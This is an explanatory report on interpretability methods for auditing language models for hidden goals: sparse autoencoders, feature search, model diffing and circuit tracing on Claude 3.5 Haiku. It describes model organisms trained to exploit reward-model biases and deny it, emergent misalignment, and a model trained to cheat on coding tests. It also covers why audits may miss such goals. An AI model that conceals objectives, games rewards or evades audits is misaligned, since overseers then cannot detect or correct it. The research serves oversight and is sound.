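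Nobody knows α and β for real models. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured β at about 0.05. They speculate that α might be between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how language models improve with size. If α is 0.34, a dictionary ten times larger would find about six times as many concepts, and if α is 0.07, it would find almost ten times as many.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem may not arise. Real features fire with varying intensity. When Michaud and colleagues modelled this by letting the distance from the centre vary, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Heavy slicing should produce near-duplicate directions, but they found few in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They leave the question open.

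Even in the bad case, a larger dictionary would help with rare goals. Their formulas imply that the frequency a concept needs to get its first feature falls as N^−(1+β), so a dictionary ten times larger reaches concepts at least ten times rarer. The splitting happens mostly to common concepts, and a rare goal would be among the last to be split. However, the auditor would have to train and label millions of nearly redundant features.

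### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy for absorption changes the training loss. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

This discourages gaps in general features. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the narrow feature, so its error rises if the general feature doesn't activate. The table compares the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, both averaging 40 active features per token.

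| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. Most of its quality measures held steady or improved as its dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while those of other designs often got worse. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general one that still fired on "Lily".

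But the inner dictionaries are small, so they mix correlated concepts. Chanin and colleagues (2025) gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, because this mixing and absorption push a general feature in opposite directions and can partly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures over ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. No single setting can fix both faults for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that separate training runs may still not produce the same useful features, so an auditor who finds a suspicious feature might not find it again after retraining.

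According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google used Matryoshka training for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, the reductions in absorption described above were measured on a 2-billion-parameter model and on first letters, which are far simpler than goals. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts, but on GPT-2.

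Researchers could run a similar test on a model organism, since they know when its implanted goal should be active. They would train a classifier to detect the goal in the activations, find the SAE features that best match it, and count how often those features are inactive when the classifier detects the goal. A high count would mean that the features' inactivity is only weak evidence that the goal is inactive.

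### Grouping features and comparing sizes

Auditors who have to use an existing dictionary can try to regroup the features that a concept was split into, either by grouping features with similar directions or by grouping those that often fire together. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions usually have related meanings. For example, the features near one for inner conflict included features for balancing trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt.

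Grouping features by similar directions or by co-activation can fail for a goal that has split or been absorbed. The "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, well below the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to match features. Grouping by co-activation would fail too, because absorption stops the general feature from firing when the narrow one does. In the invented example, the chocolate and film features would rarely fire in the same conversation, and their directions might mostly reflect chocolate and films.

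A meta-SAE might do better, since it could show that both directions contain the same "please the grader" component. On GPT-2 Small, however, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and a small shared component could easily be in the unexplained 45%.

Comparing dictionaries of several sizes is more straightforward. The auditor looks for suspicious broad features in a small dictionary, then checks which narrower features in a larger one have similar directions. Adding dictionaries a quarter and a sixteenth the size of the main one takes about 31% more compute if all three are trained on the same text. But the small dictionary may have no feature for a rarely triggered goal, which would leave the auditor with only the fragments in the large one.

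## Searching millions of features for a goal

Even if a dictionary contains a feature for a hidden objective, the auditor still has to find it. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has 121 features active on an average token, so a 500-token conversation gives the auditor about 60,000 activations to look through. Reading all 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, at one minute each, would take one person about 100 working years. Searching the labels for a word like "deception" is quick, but it works only if the auditor guesses the right word and the label is accurate.

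Auditors score every feature and read only the highest-scoring ones. Some scores can be computed from ordinary prompts alone, while others require examples of the bad behaviour itself.

### The strongest features before the answer begins

One simple score is how strongly a feature fires on the assistant token, which marks the start of the model's reply. By then the model has processed the question but written nothing, so the features active there may reflect what it is about to do. The auditor needs prompts that bring out the goal, but doesn't have to know which ones do. Computation grows in proportion to dictionary size, because the encoder computes an activation for every feature, but the auditor has no more to read if they always stop at the top 20. However, if a goal has split into several features in a larger dictionary, each may fire too weakly to rank in the top 20.

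Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on their Llama 3.3 70B replication, the model organism that exploits reward-model biases and denies doing so. They used an off-the-shelf SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. For each feature, they summed its activation on the assistant token over all the prompts from the organism's preference training, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. The prompts came from another public set of chats, so an outside auditor could have used similar ones.

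One of the 20, feature 30277, fired on the tokens where the model exploited a bias. It fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films, encouraged the user to vote or turned a contrast into a compare-and-contrast list. It also fired on the synthetic documents used to implant the goal, where they described the biases or cited an Oxford study. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a common mechanism for these behaviours and connected it to what it had read about reward models.

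The feature had a different meaning in the original Llama, where it fired mainly on technical and scientific text in LMSYS-Chat-1M, such as chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. An automatic label based on those passages would probably be something like "technical terms", which an auditor could easily skip. To see the pattern, the auditor would have to read where the feature fires in the altered model's own answers and work out what films, decimals and voting have in common. Sheshadri and colleagues did this already knowing the list of biases. They hadn't run an auditing game and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team uncover the goal.

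The finding is also correlational. Researchers could test it by steering the feature and by running the original Llama on the same answers. A more automated search did little to help an AI investigator with other Llama model organisms. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 generic prompts, leaving out tokens whose features had no common theme.

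### Contrasting prompts

Many of the strongest features on any token represent ordinary things such as the topic or the chat format. An auditor can cancel these out by comparing two groups of prompts that differ mainly in one respect. The score is the difference between a feature's average activations in the two groups:

score = |mean activation in group A − mean activation in group B|

The auditor has to know enough to sort the prompts into two groups. For the organism that favoured a cloud provider, one group would address enterprise customers and the other free customers. The auditor could find the relevant features without knowing what the model does for enterprise customers, but would need a reason to suspect that the type of customer matters. A goal that is equally active in both groups cancels out along with the topic and format. This could easily happen with the reward-model organism,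 which exploits biases on all kinds of questions.

Comparing a single pair of prompts narrows the list of features only moderately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs for all 26 layers of a Gemma model, with 425,984 features in total. Between 10,700 and 31,100 of them, or about 2.5 to 7.3%, activated differently on the two versions of a prompt. Averaging over many pairs helps, because the features that differ for incidental reasons vary from pair to pair.

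Larger dictionaries also produce more chance matches. If 1% of irrelevant features pass a test by luck, an auditor testing 2.1 million features gets about 21,000 false leads. A stricter threshold removes most of them without requiring much more data. If the noise follows a normal distribution, keeping the expected number of false leads below one takes about 70% more examples for 34 million features than for 65,000. Finding suitable prompts is likely to be harder than collecting enough of them.

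### Comparing the model before and after training

If the developer has a copy of the model from before the training that could have introduced a goal, an auditor can run both versions on the same text and rank features by how much their average activation increased. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The OpenAI team reproduced it with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank.

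Their SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active per token. They had trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. To find the features behind the malicious answers, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to elicit them, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that made it most malicious. Then they tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent, and kept ten.

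The feature with the strongest effect among these, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, had the tenth-largest rise in activation. In pretraining text it fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers. Several of the other nine features represented kinds of sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice.

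Steering accounts for most of the work. At one answer per question, testing 1,000 features takes 44,000 answers, and testing all 2.1 million would take 92 million. A fixed shortlist keeps the number of answers from growing with the dictionary, but a larger dictionary has more candidates for the same number of places.

Wang and colleagues had chosen those 44 questions to bring out the malicious answers, so an auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't have them. The team therefore repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The table shows where the ten features ranked.

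| Feature | Rank using the 44 questions | Rank using the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

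The four features that steered the model most strongly were still in the top 100, out of 2.1 million. An auditor could read 100 features in a few hours and would probably be alarmed by the toxic persona. But the later steps used a grader that recognized malicious answers, and nobody can build a grader for an unknown goal. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well the steering step would work without such a grader.

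They also describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, which was easy to reproduce and grade. The fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that the malicious features were likely to be among its largest effects, and the models gave malicious answers openly. The closest case to a hidden objective was a model trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than before that training.

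A model's full post-training teaches it thousands of things, so many harmless features would also rise. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces this problem by training a second model on good answers from the same field and comparing the two fine-tuned models. This cancels out features that rise because of the field itself, and the researchers manually select from the 200 features with the largest increases in each field. But an auditor can train the second model only after identifying which part of the training data is suspicious.

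### From a bad answer to the features behind it

The features that change most during training needn't be the ones that cause a particular behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from the behaviour instead. For each feature, they ask how much less likely a bad answer would become if the activation had only an average amount of that feature's direction. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature, which is too expensive for a dictionary of two million. They estimate it with

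δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the answer's loss changes with the activation, and loss is higher for less likely answers. Suppose that, along d, the component of a is 3, the component of ā is 0.5 and the component of g is −0.2. Then δ is 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5. Returning the activation's component to its average would raise the loss by about 0.5, which makes the whole answer about 40% less likely.

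One forward and one backward pass of the model give the gradient for every feature at once. Each feature then needs a few multiplications per token, so the remaining work grows in proportion to dictionary size but stays manageable. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between a and ā, so it can be badly wrong where the model's response levels off.

To isolate the behaviour, the researchers subtract the score for a good answer to the same prompt and average over many pairs. They tested this on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, using 35 pairs of answers. They also tested it on a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both tests, they steered with the 100 features that had the highest attribution scores and with the 100 whose activation differed most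 between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both tests. It fired on emotionally charged political argument and promoted words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% in the health test and undesirable validation by 40% in the validation test. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature and were surprised that one feature could drive such different behaviours. The feature is a useful clue, but its label hardly explains why a model would agree with a user's false beliefs.

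Attribution needs only one model, so it is useful for goals of unknown origin. It could also help with feature absorption, where a narrower feature stops a general one from firing on some tokens. The formula uses the activation's component along each direction and does not use the encoder, so the general feature could still score highly on those tokens.

The auditor needs to have noticed the bad behaviour already, but doesn't need to know the reason for it. An auditor puzzled by chocolate in a soup recipe could compare that answer with one that leaves it out, and might find a feature connected to scoring. If the model always adds chocolate, the auditor has no natural second answer to compare. The feature that ranks highest might also just represent chocolate, since such a feature makes the word more likely.

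### Whether the dictionary's training text described the goal

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the SAE in Anthropic's original auditing game was trained on the synthetic documents that described the reward-model biases. These documents give the SAE many examples from which to learn a feature for the goal, and they can also make that feature easy to label. If a feature fires both when the model exploits a bias and on a document explaining that AI systems exploit such biases, an auditor who reads the document has nearly found the goal.

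The replication's SAE wasn't trained on those documents, but it still had a feature that fired on the exploited biases, so an SAE can learn such a feature without them. In ordinary chats, however, the feature's strongest examples were about chemistry and other technical subjects. The two studies used different language models and different SAEs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents. A cleaner test would be to train two SAEs on the same model organism, one with the documents and one without, and give each to auditors who don't know the goal.

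OpenAI found its persona features with an SAE trained only on pretraining text, before the fine-tuning. This probably worked because villains and sarcasm are common in such text, and the fine-tuning strengthened concepts the model already had. A goal built from rarer concepts might have no existing feature for fine-tuning to strengthen.

Adding relevant text to an SAE's training data doesn't always help much. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAE features to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, and compared them with a linear probe on the raw activations. Training the SAE further on chats in which the model wrote the replies closed about half the gap between the SAE and the probe. Adding the prompts used to train the probe made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some features so they could learn new concepts. Training on a small amount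 of relevant text alone, as Wu and Che did, may work better than mixing that text into a large dataset.

Nobody writes documents describing a goal that a model acquires by accident. A developer can still train an SAE on the data and conversations from the model's post-training, where the goal may be active. Feature labels based on that text would describe the model's behavior, and the auditor would have to infer the goal behind it.

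### Whether simpler tools do as well

Several studies suggest that SAEs add little to methods that take less compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page. They trained some classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations and others on up to 128 SAE features, chosen for how much they differed between the two classes. They simulated a researcher who picks whichever classifier does best on validation data. When SAE classifiers were added to the options, the researcher picked one for 14 of the tasks, and the average score on new examples fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help when training examples were few or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

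The features could also be narrower than they looked. One identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. A feature for a goal might similarly fail to fire in other languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAEs provide insights that ordinary classifiers don't. One feature led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, and another led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a dataset ended with full stops more often than the human ones. They could make both discoveries with logistic regression too, although the single SAE feature classified the mislabelled grammar sentences considerably better.

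Smith and colleagues' linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even when they came with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, so some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error. As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the team's later move from ambitious reverse-engineering to tasks with measurable results.

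Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random SAEs, which scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When a single feature had to classify text, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. Some of their features had sensible labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. A plausible label at the top of a ranking is therefore weak evidence of a goal. An auditor could repeat the search with a partly random SAE and see whether it produces equally suspicious features.

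However, the baseline with those scores was only partly random. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that began unrelated to a concept could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions, the variance explained fell from 85% to 58%, and the score for targeted edits fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

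### Whether dictionaries can find what nobody suspected

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that most of these negative results come from tasks where researchers already know the concept. A probe for harmful requests, for example, needs examples of harmful requests. With a dictionary, a researcher can search for concepts that predict some outcome without specifying them in advance. An unreliable feature is also less of a problem here, because the researcher can use it to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis without relying on the feature.

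One example from Peng and colleagues is a study that used SAE features to find what makes people click on news headlines. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people rated them as more helpful. Another is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which showed that a model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. Neither example involved a concealed goal. Peng and colleagues list finding a model's undesirable behaviours as a future use of SAEs.

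OpenAI's work supports part of their argument. Wang and colleagues knew that the fine-tuned models were malicious, but the SAE led them to suspect that a villainous character was responsible, and steering supported this. They report faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues also expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures. An auditor who has noticed strange behaviour and wants to know its cause therefore has some reason to use an SAE.

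The evidence is weaker when the auditor hasn't noticed anything. Besides using probes, the auditor can then have a language model read two models' answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an SAE-based method for discovering unexpected differences. The language model did about as well and usually described the differences at a more abstract level, which is probably what an auditor looking for a goal needs.

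Auditors with both copies of a model can also compare the weights directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction in the difference between the two sets of weights, which isolates the implanted behaviour. On AuditBench, this method greatly improved on earlier ones for organisms trained on synthetic documents, but helped little for those trained on example conversations. A black-box alternative that amplifies the differences between two models' token probabilities did as well, and it needs neither a dictionary nor the original model.

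If a goal hasn't yet affected a model's answers, another language model can't detect it by reading them, but searching a sparse autoencoder's features might reveal it. That would be the strongest reason to search features, but neither OpenAI's studies nor the Llama replication tested it. The models in those studies were already acting on what they had learned, and the researchers knew what to look for.

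## Circuit tracing and the hidden goal it traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of active features doesn't show which ones the model used to produce its answer. A feature for pleasing a grader might be active throughout a conversation but have no effect on most of the sentences in it. Circuit tracing estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to one output token, and presents the result as an attribution graph. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. Ameisen and colleagues explain how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including a version with an implanted goal.

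### Replacing the MLPs

SAEs are awkward for tracing circuits. An SAE reconstructs the activation at one layer, but the next layer's MLP applies a nonlinear function to thousands of neurons, so the effect of one SAE feature on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features replace the neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by how strongly the feature is active.

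In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature helps to predict the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted output of that layer's MLP is

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

The matrix W_(2→ℓ), for example, contains the vectors that layer 2's features write to layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each active feature i:

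λ tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i)

Here w_i is all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active features rather than the sum of their strengths.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets features write to many layers because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. Separate transcoders for each layer learn a series of near-duplicate features. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with per-layer transcoders, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer.

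### The local replacement model

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the CLT's predictions for the outputs of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features. They tested the replacement on fairly hard tokens, which the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Its most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time, and the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. But errors in early layers feed into later ones and can build up.

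The researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt, because a stand-in whose output often differs from the original's is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors that rescale activations.

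The local replacement model's output is then identical to the original's, however bad the CLT is, because the constants make up for any error. In the graph, these constants are the error nodes. They contribute to later nodes but have no incoming connections, so an auditor who reaches one can't trace the computation further back.

### From connections to a readable graph

With the attention patterns and rescaling factors frozen, the input to every feature is a simple sum. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

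contribution(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w(s→t) is a linear weight. The weight adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder row, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads, which are the separate units that make up an attention layer. If the target is active, its strength equals the sum of the contributions.

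Suppose an auditor wants to know why a "recommend a film" feature has a strength of 2.0.

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please the grader" feature | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| "Cinema" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Answer briefly" feature | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The features contribute 1.4 and the error nodes 0.6, so 30% of the target's strength is unexplained. The auditor can keep tracing back from the three features but not from the error nodes. The unexplained share grows with each step. If error nodes supply 30% of every feature's strength, a path three steps long accounts for only 0.7³, or 34%, of the final feature's strength.

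Ameisen and colleagues calculated two scores for each graph. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. Replacement measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. For one example prompt, graphs from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the per-layer graph. This higher replacement score is one advantage of the CLT's shorter paths.

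A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every contribution and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. In the film example the absolute values total 2.4, so the grader feature gets 1.0/2.4, or 42%. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

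B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and I is the identity matrix. By default the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles, which analysts group by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about an organization's initials, for example, three features fired on the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered. Grouping makes the graph readable, but the final diagram then depends partly on what the analyst considers relevant.

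### Testing the graph by steering

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers need to check it against the real model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the real model and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it used the state as an intermediate step.

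Some results that appear to confirm the graph are much weaker evidence than others. When the researchers change a CLT feature, they set the MLP outputs to fixed values up to a chosen layer and let the rest of the model run normally. Within the fixed layers, direct effects on other features follow from the same arithmetic as the graph, so they would match it even if the model worked differently. The final output is the best test because it could easily differ from what the graph predicts.

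Researchers also often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal strength to change an answer, because setting them to zero has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

### A goal present in every conversation

The model with the implanted goal was the original reward-model organism, which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of the biases, and further training rewarded it for acting on only some of them. Sheshadri and colleagues later replicated the organism on Llama.

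Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, a third as many as their largest CLT for ordinary Haiku had. The CLT's training text included the fictional documents but no conversations. On pretraining text, one of its features fired almost only on passages that mentioned the Oxford study or the biases.

The researchers tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. When they formatted these as conversations between a human and an assistant, the feature fired on all 100, whatever the subject. Without the chat format, it fired only on a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris (one of the biases concerned poems). Five other features that seemed related to the biases fired on 19% to 100% of the chats but on at most 3% of the unformatted prompts.

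In the attribution graphs, these bias features received most of their input from features for the chat format and for AI. Training had apparently tied the biases to the assistant character the model plays, so the model represented the goal even in conversations where the goal had no bearing on the response.

The researchers then traced three answers. In the first, a user asked for a one-line poem. The model wrote one and added a second rhyme about the pleasure of writing it, as it did about 85% of the time. Training had never directly rewarded this behaviour. In the graph for "And", the first word of the extra rhyme, bias features and poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text.

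In the second case, a user asked for top law schools. After listing five, the model advised the user to call 911 if they ever witnessed a crime. When the researchers sampled 50 new endings from the same point, 42% mentioned 911 and 56% encouraged the user to vote. The bias features combined with features for law to promote phrases such as "by the way", along with features for contacting the authorities and for voting.

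The third user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". Training had directly rewarded adding chocolate to recipes. This time the path through the bias features was weak, and features for herbs and other parts of recipes promoted chocolate more strongly without going through them. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a separate, hardwired habit of mentioning chocolate in connection with recipes.

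| Behaviour | Directly trained | Normal | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 | no | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote | yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient | yes | "chocolate" | "vegetables" |

The 48% is the probability of a rhyme in the traced example. The percentages for 911 and voting come from 50 samples each, so 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, but the drops are far too large to be chance. They are also changes in the model's actual output, which the graph's arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

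The soup case shows how an auditor could trace an answer correctly and still miss the goal. The strongest path in that graph suggests an odd habit about recipes, not an attempt to please a reward model. The rhyme and the 911 advice reveal more, because the model had to apply a bias described in its training data to a situation it hadn't been trained on. If further training turned more of the model's behaviour into habits, the goal might become harder to see in the answers it had influenced most. But direct training doesn't always have this effect. The model was also trained to give the advice to vote, and that advice disappeared when the researchers suppressed the bias features.

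### What the researchers already knew

Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal before they started, so they could recognize a feature about the Oxford study as important. They also chose to trace answers in which the goal had an obvious effect. In a separate exercise, human teams had searched for the goal in a model of this type without being told what it was.

The bias feature was also unusually easy to interpret because the CLT, like the SAE in the original auditing game, was trained on documents that described the goal. The Llama replication had no such documents to help interpret the corresponding feature.

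Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their methods could identify subtler goals that specific documents don't describe. A goal a model acquires by accident would usually be of this kind.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest auditing a model's most strongly ingrained characteristics by looking for features that are active in every conversation. This could help an auditor who doesn't know the model's goal. The auditor would run the same text with and without the chat format and list the features that are active only with it. This would catch a goal that is active in every conversation, which comparing two groups of conversations would miss.

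The list would include many harmless features, such as those for politeness or for the format. If even one in 10,000 of the CLT's features behaved this way, the auditor would have 1,000 to read. The comparison would also miss a goal that is active only with certain users, as in the organism that favoured a cloud provider when its users were enterprise customers.

The researchers are cautious about what a failed search would mean. They say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their present method would miss computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should change an auditor's opinion only a little. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and tracing would reveal a quarter of such objectives. If it reveals nothing, the suspicion should fall only to

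(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

The one in four chance of success per prompt is an assumption. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but that is a different quantity. Tracing more prompts would help if the failures were independent, since ten prompts would then all fail only 6% of the time. But if the CLT has no feature for the goal, the graphs will probably fail on every prompt.

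### Whether the graph shows the model's real path

A CLT can reproduce a model's activations without computing them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then comparing the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and they diverged further over the following layers. Individual features did somewhat better in a different test. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

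Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made features easier to interpret, but they didn't improve this kind of faithfulness. As the dictionary grew, the direction of the effects became slightly less accurate, and their size became much less accurate after several layers. An auditor who chose a CLT only by its reconstruction error could therefore get one whose graphs are less reliable over long paths.

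One problem is how the method treats repeated features. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The simpler CLT graph didn't show this interaction, so it is wrong if the original model works that way.

A 2026 study by Georg Lange and colleagues, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), found evidence that training can push CLTs towards such errors. Lange and colleagues built a tiny two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It received four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checked whether a differed from b and whether c differed from d, and the second layer checked whether both pairs differed.

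Their CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were active. Its first-layer features had learned which combinations of inputs should give a positive answer and wrote that answer directly to the second layer. A graph based on this CLT would show one step where the network takes two. Separate transcoders for each layer reproduced both steps.

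The sparsity penalty helps explain the shortcut, because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the concatenated vector has a length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. For 16 layers, the lengths are 4 and 16. The penalty also passes the length through a tanh function, which flattens out, so extra layers add even less. A deeper model therefore gives a CLT more steps to skip and a larger reduction in the penalty for skipping them. But a shortcut may need a separate feature for each combination of inputs, which could be impractical for complicated computations.

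Lange and colleagues also found signs of this in real language models. In their CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers. The two kinds of transcoder also suggested different explanations of how Gemma continued a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The CLT's graph looked like pure memorization, while the per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Nobody knows which explanation is correct, so the CLT is not necessarily wrong here.

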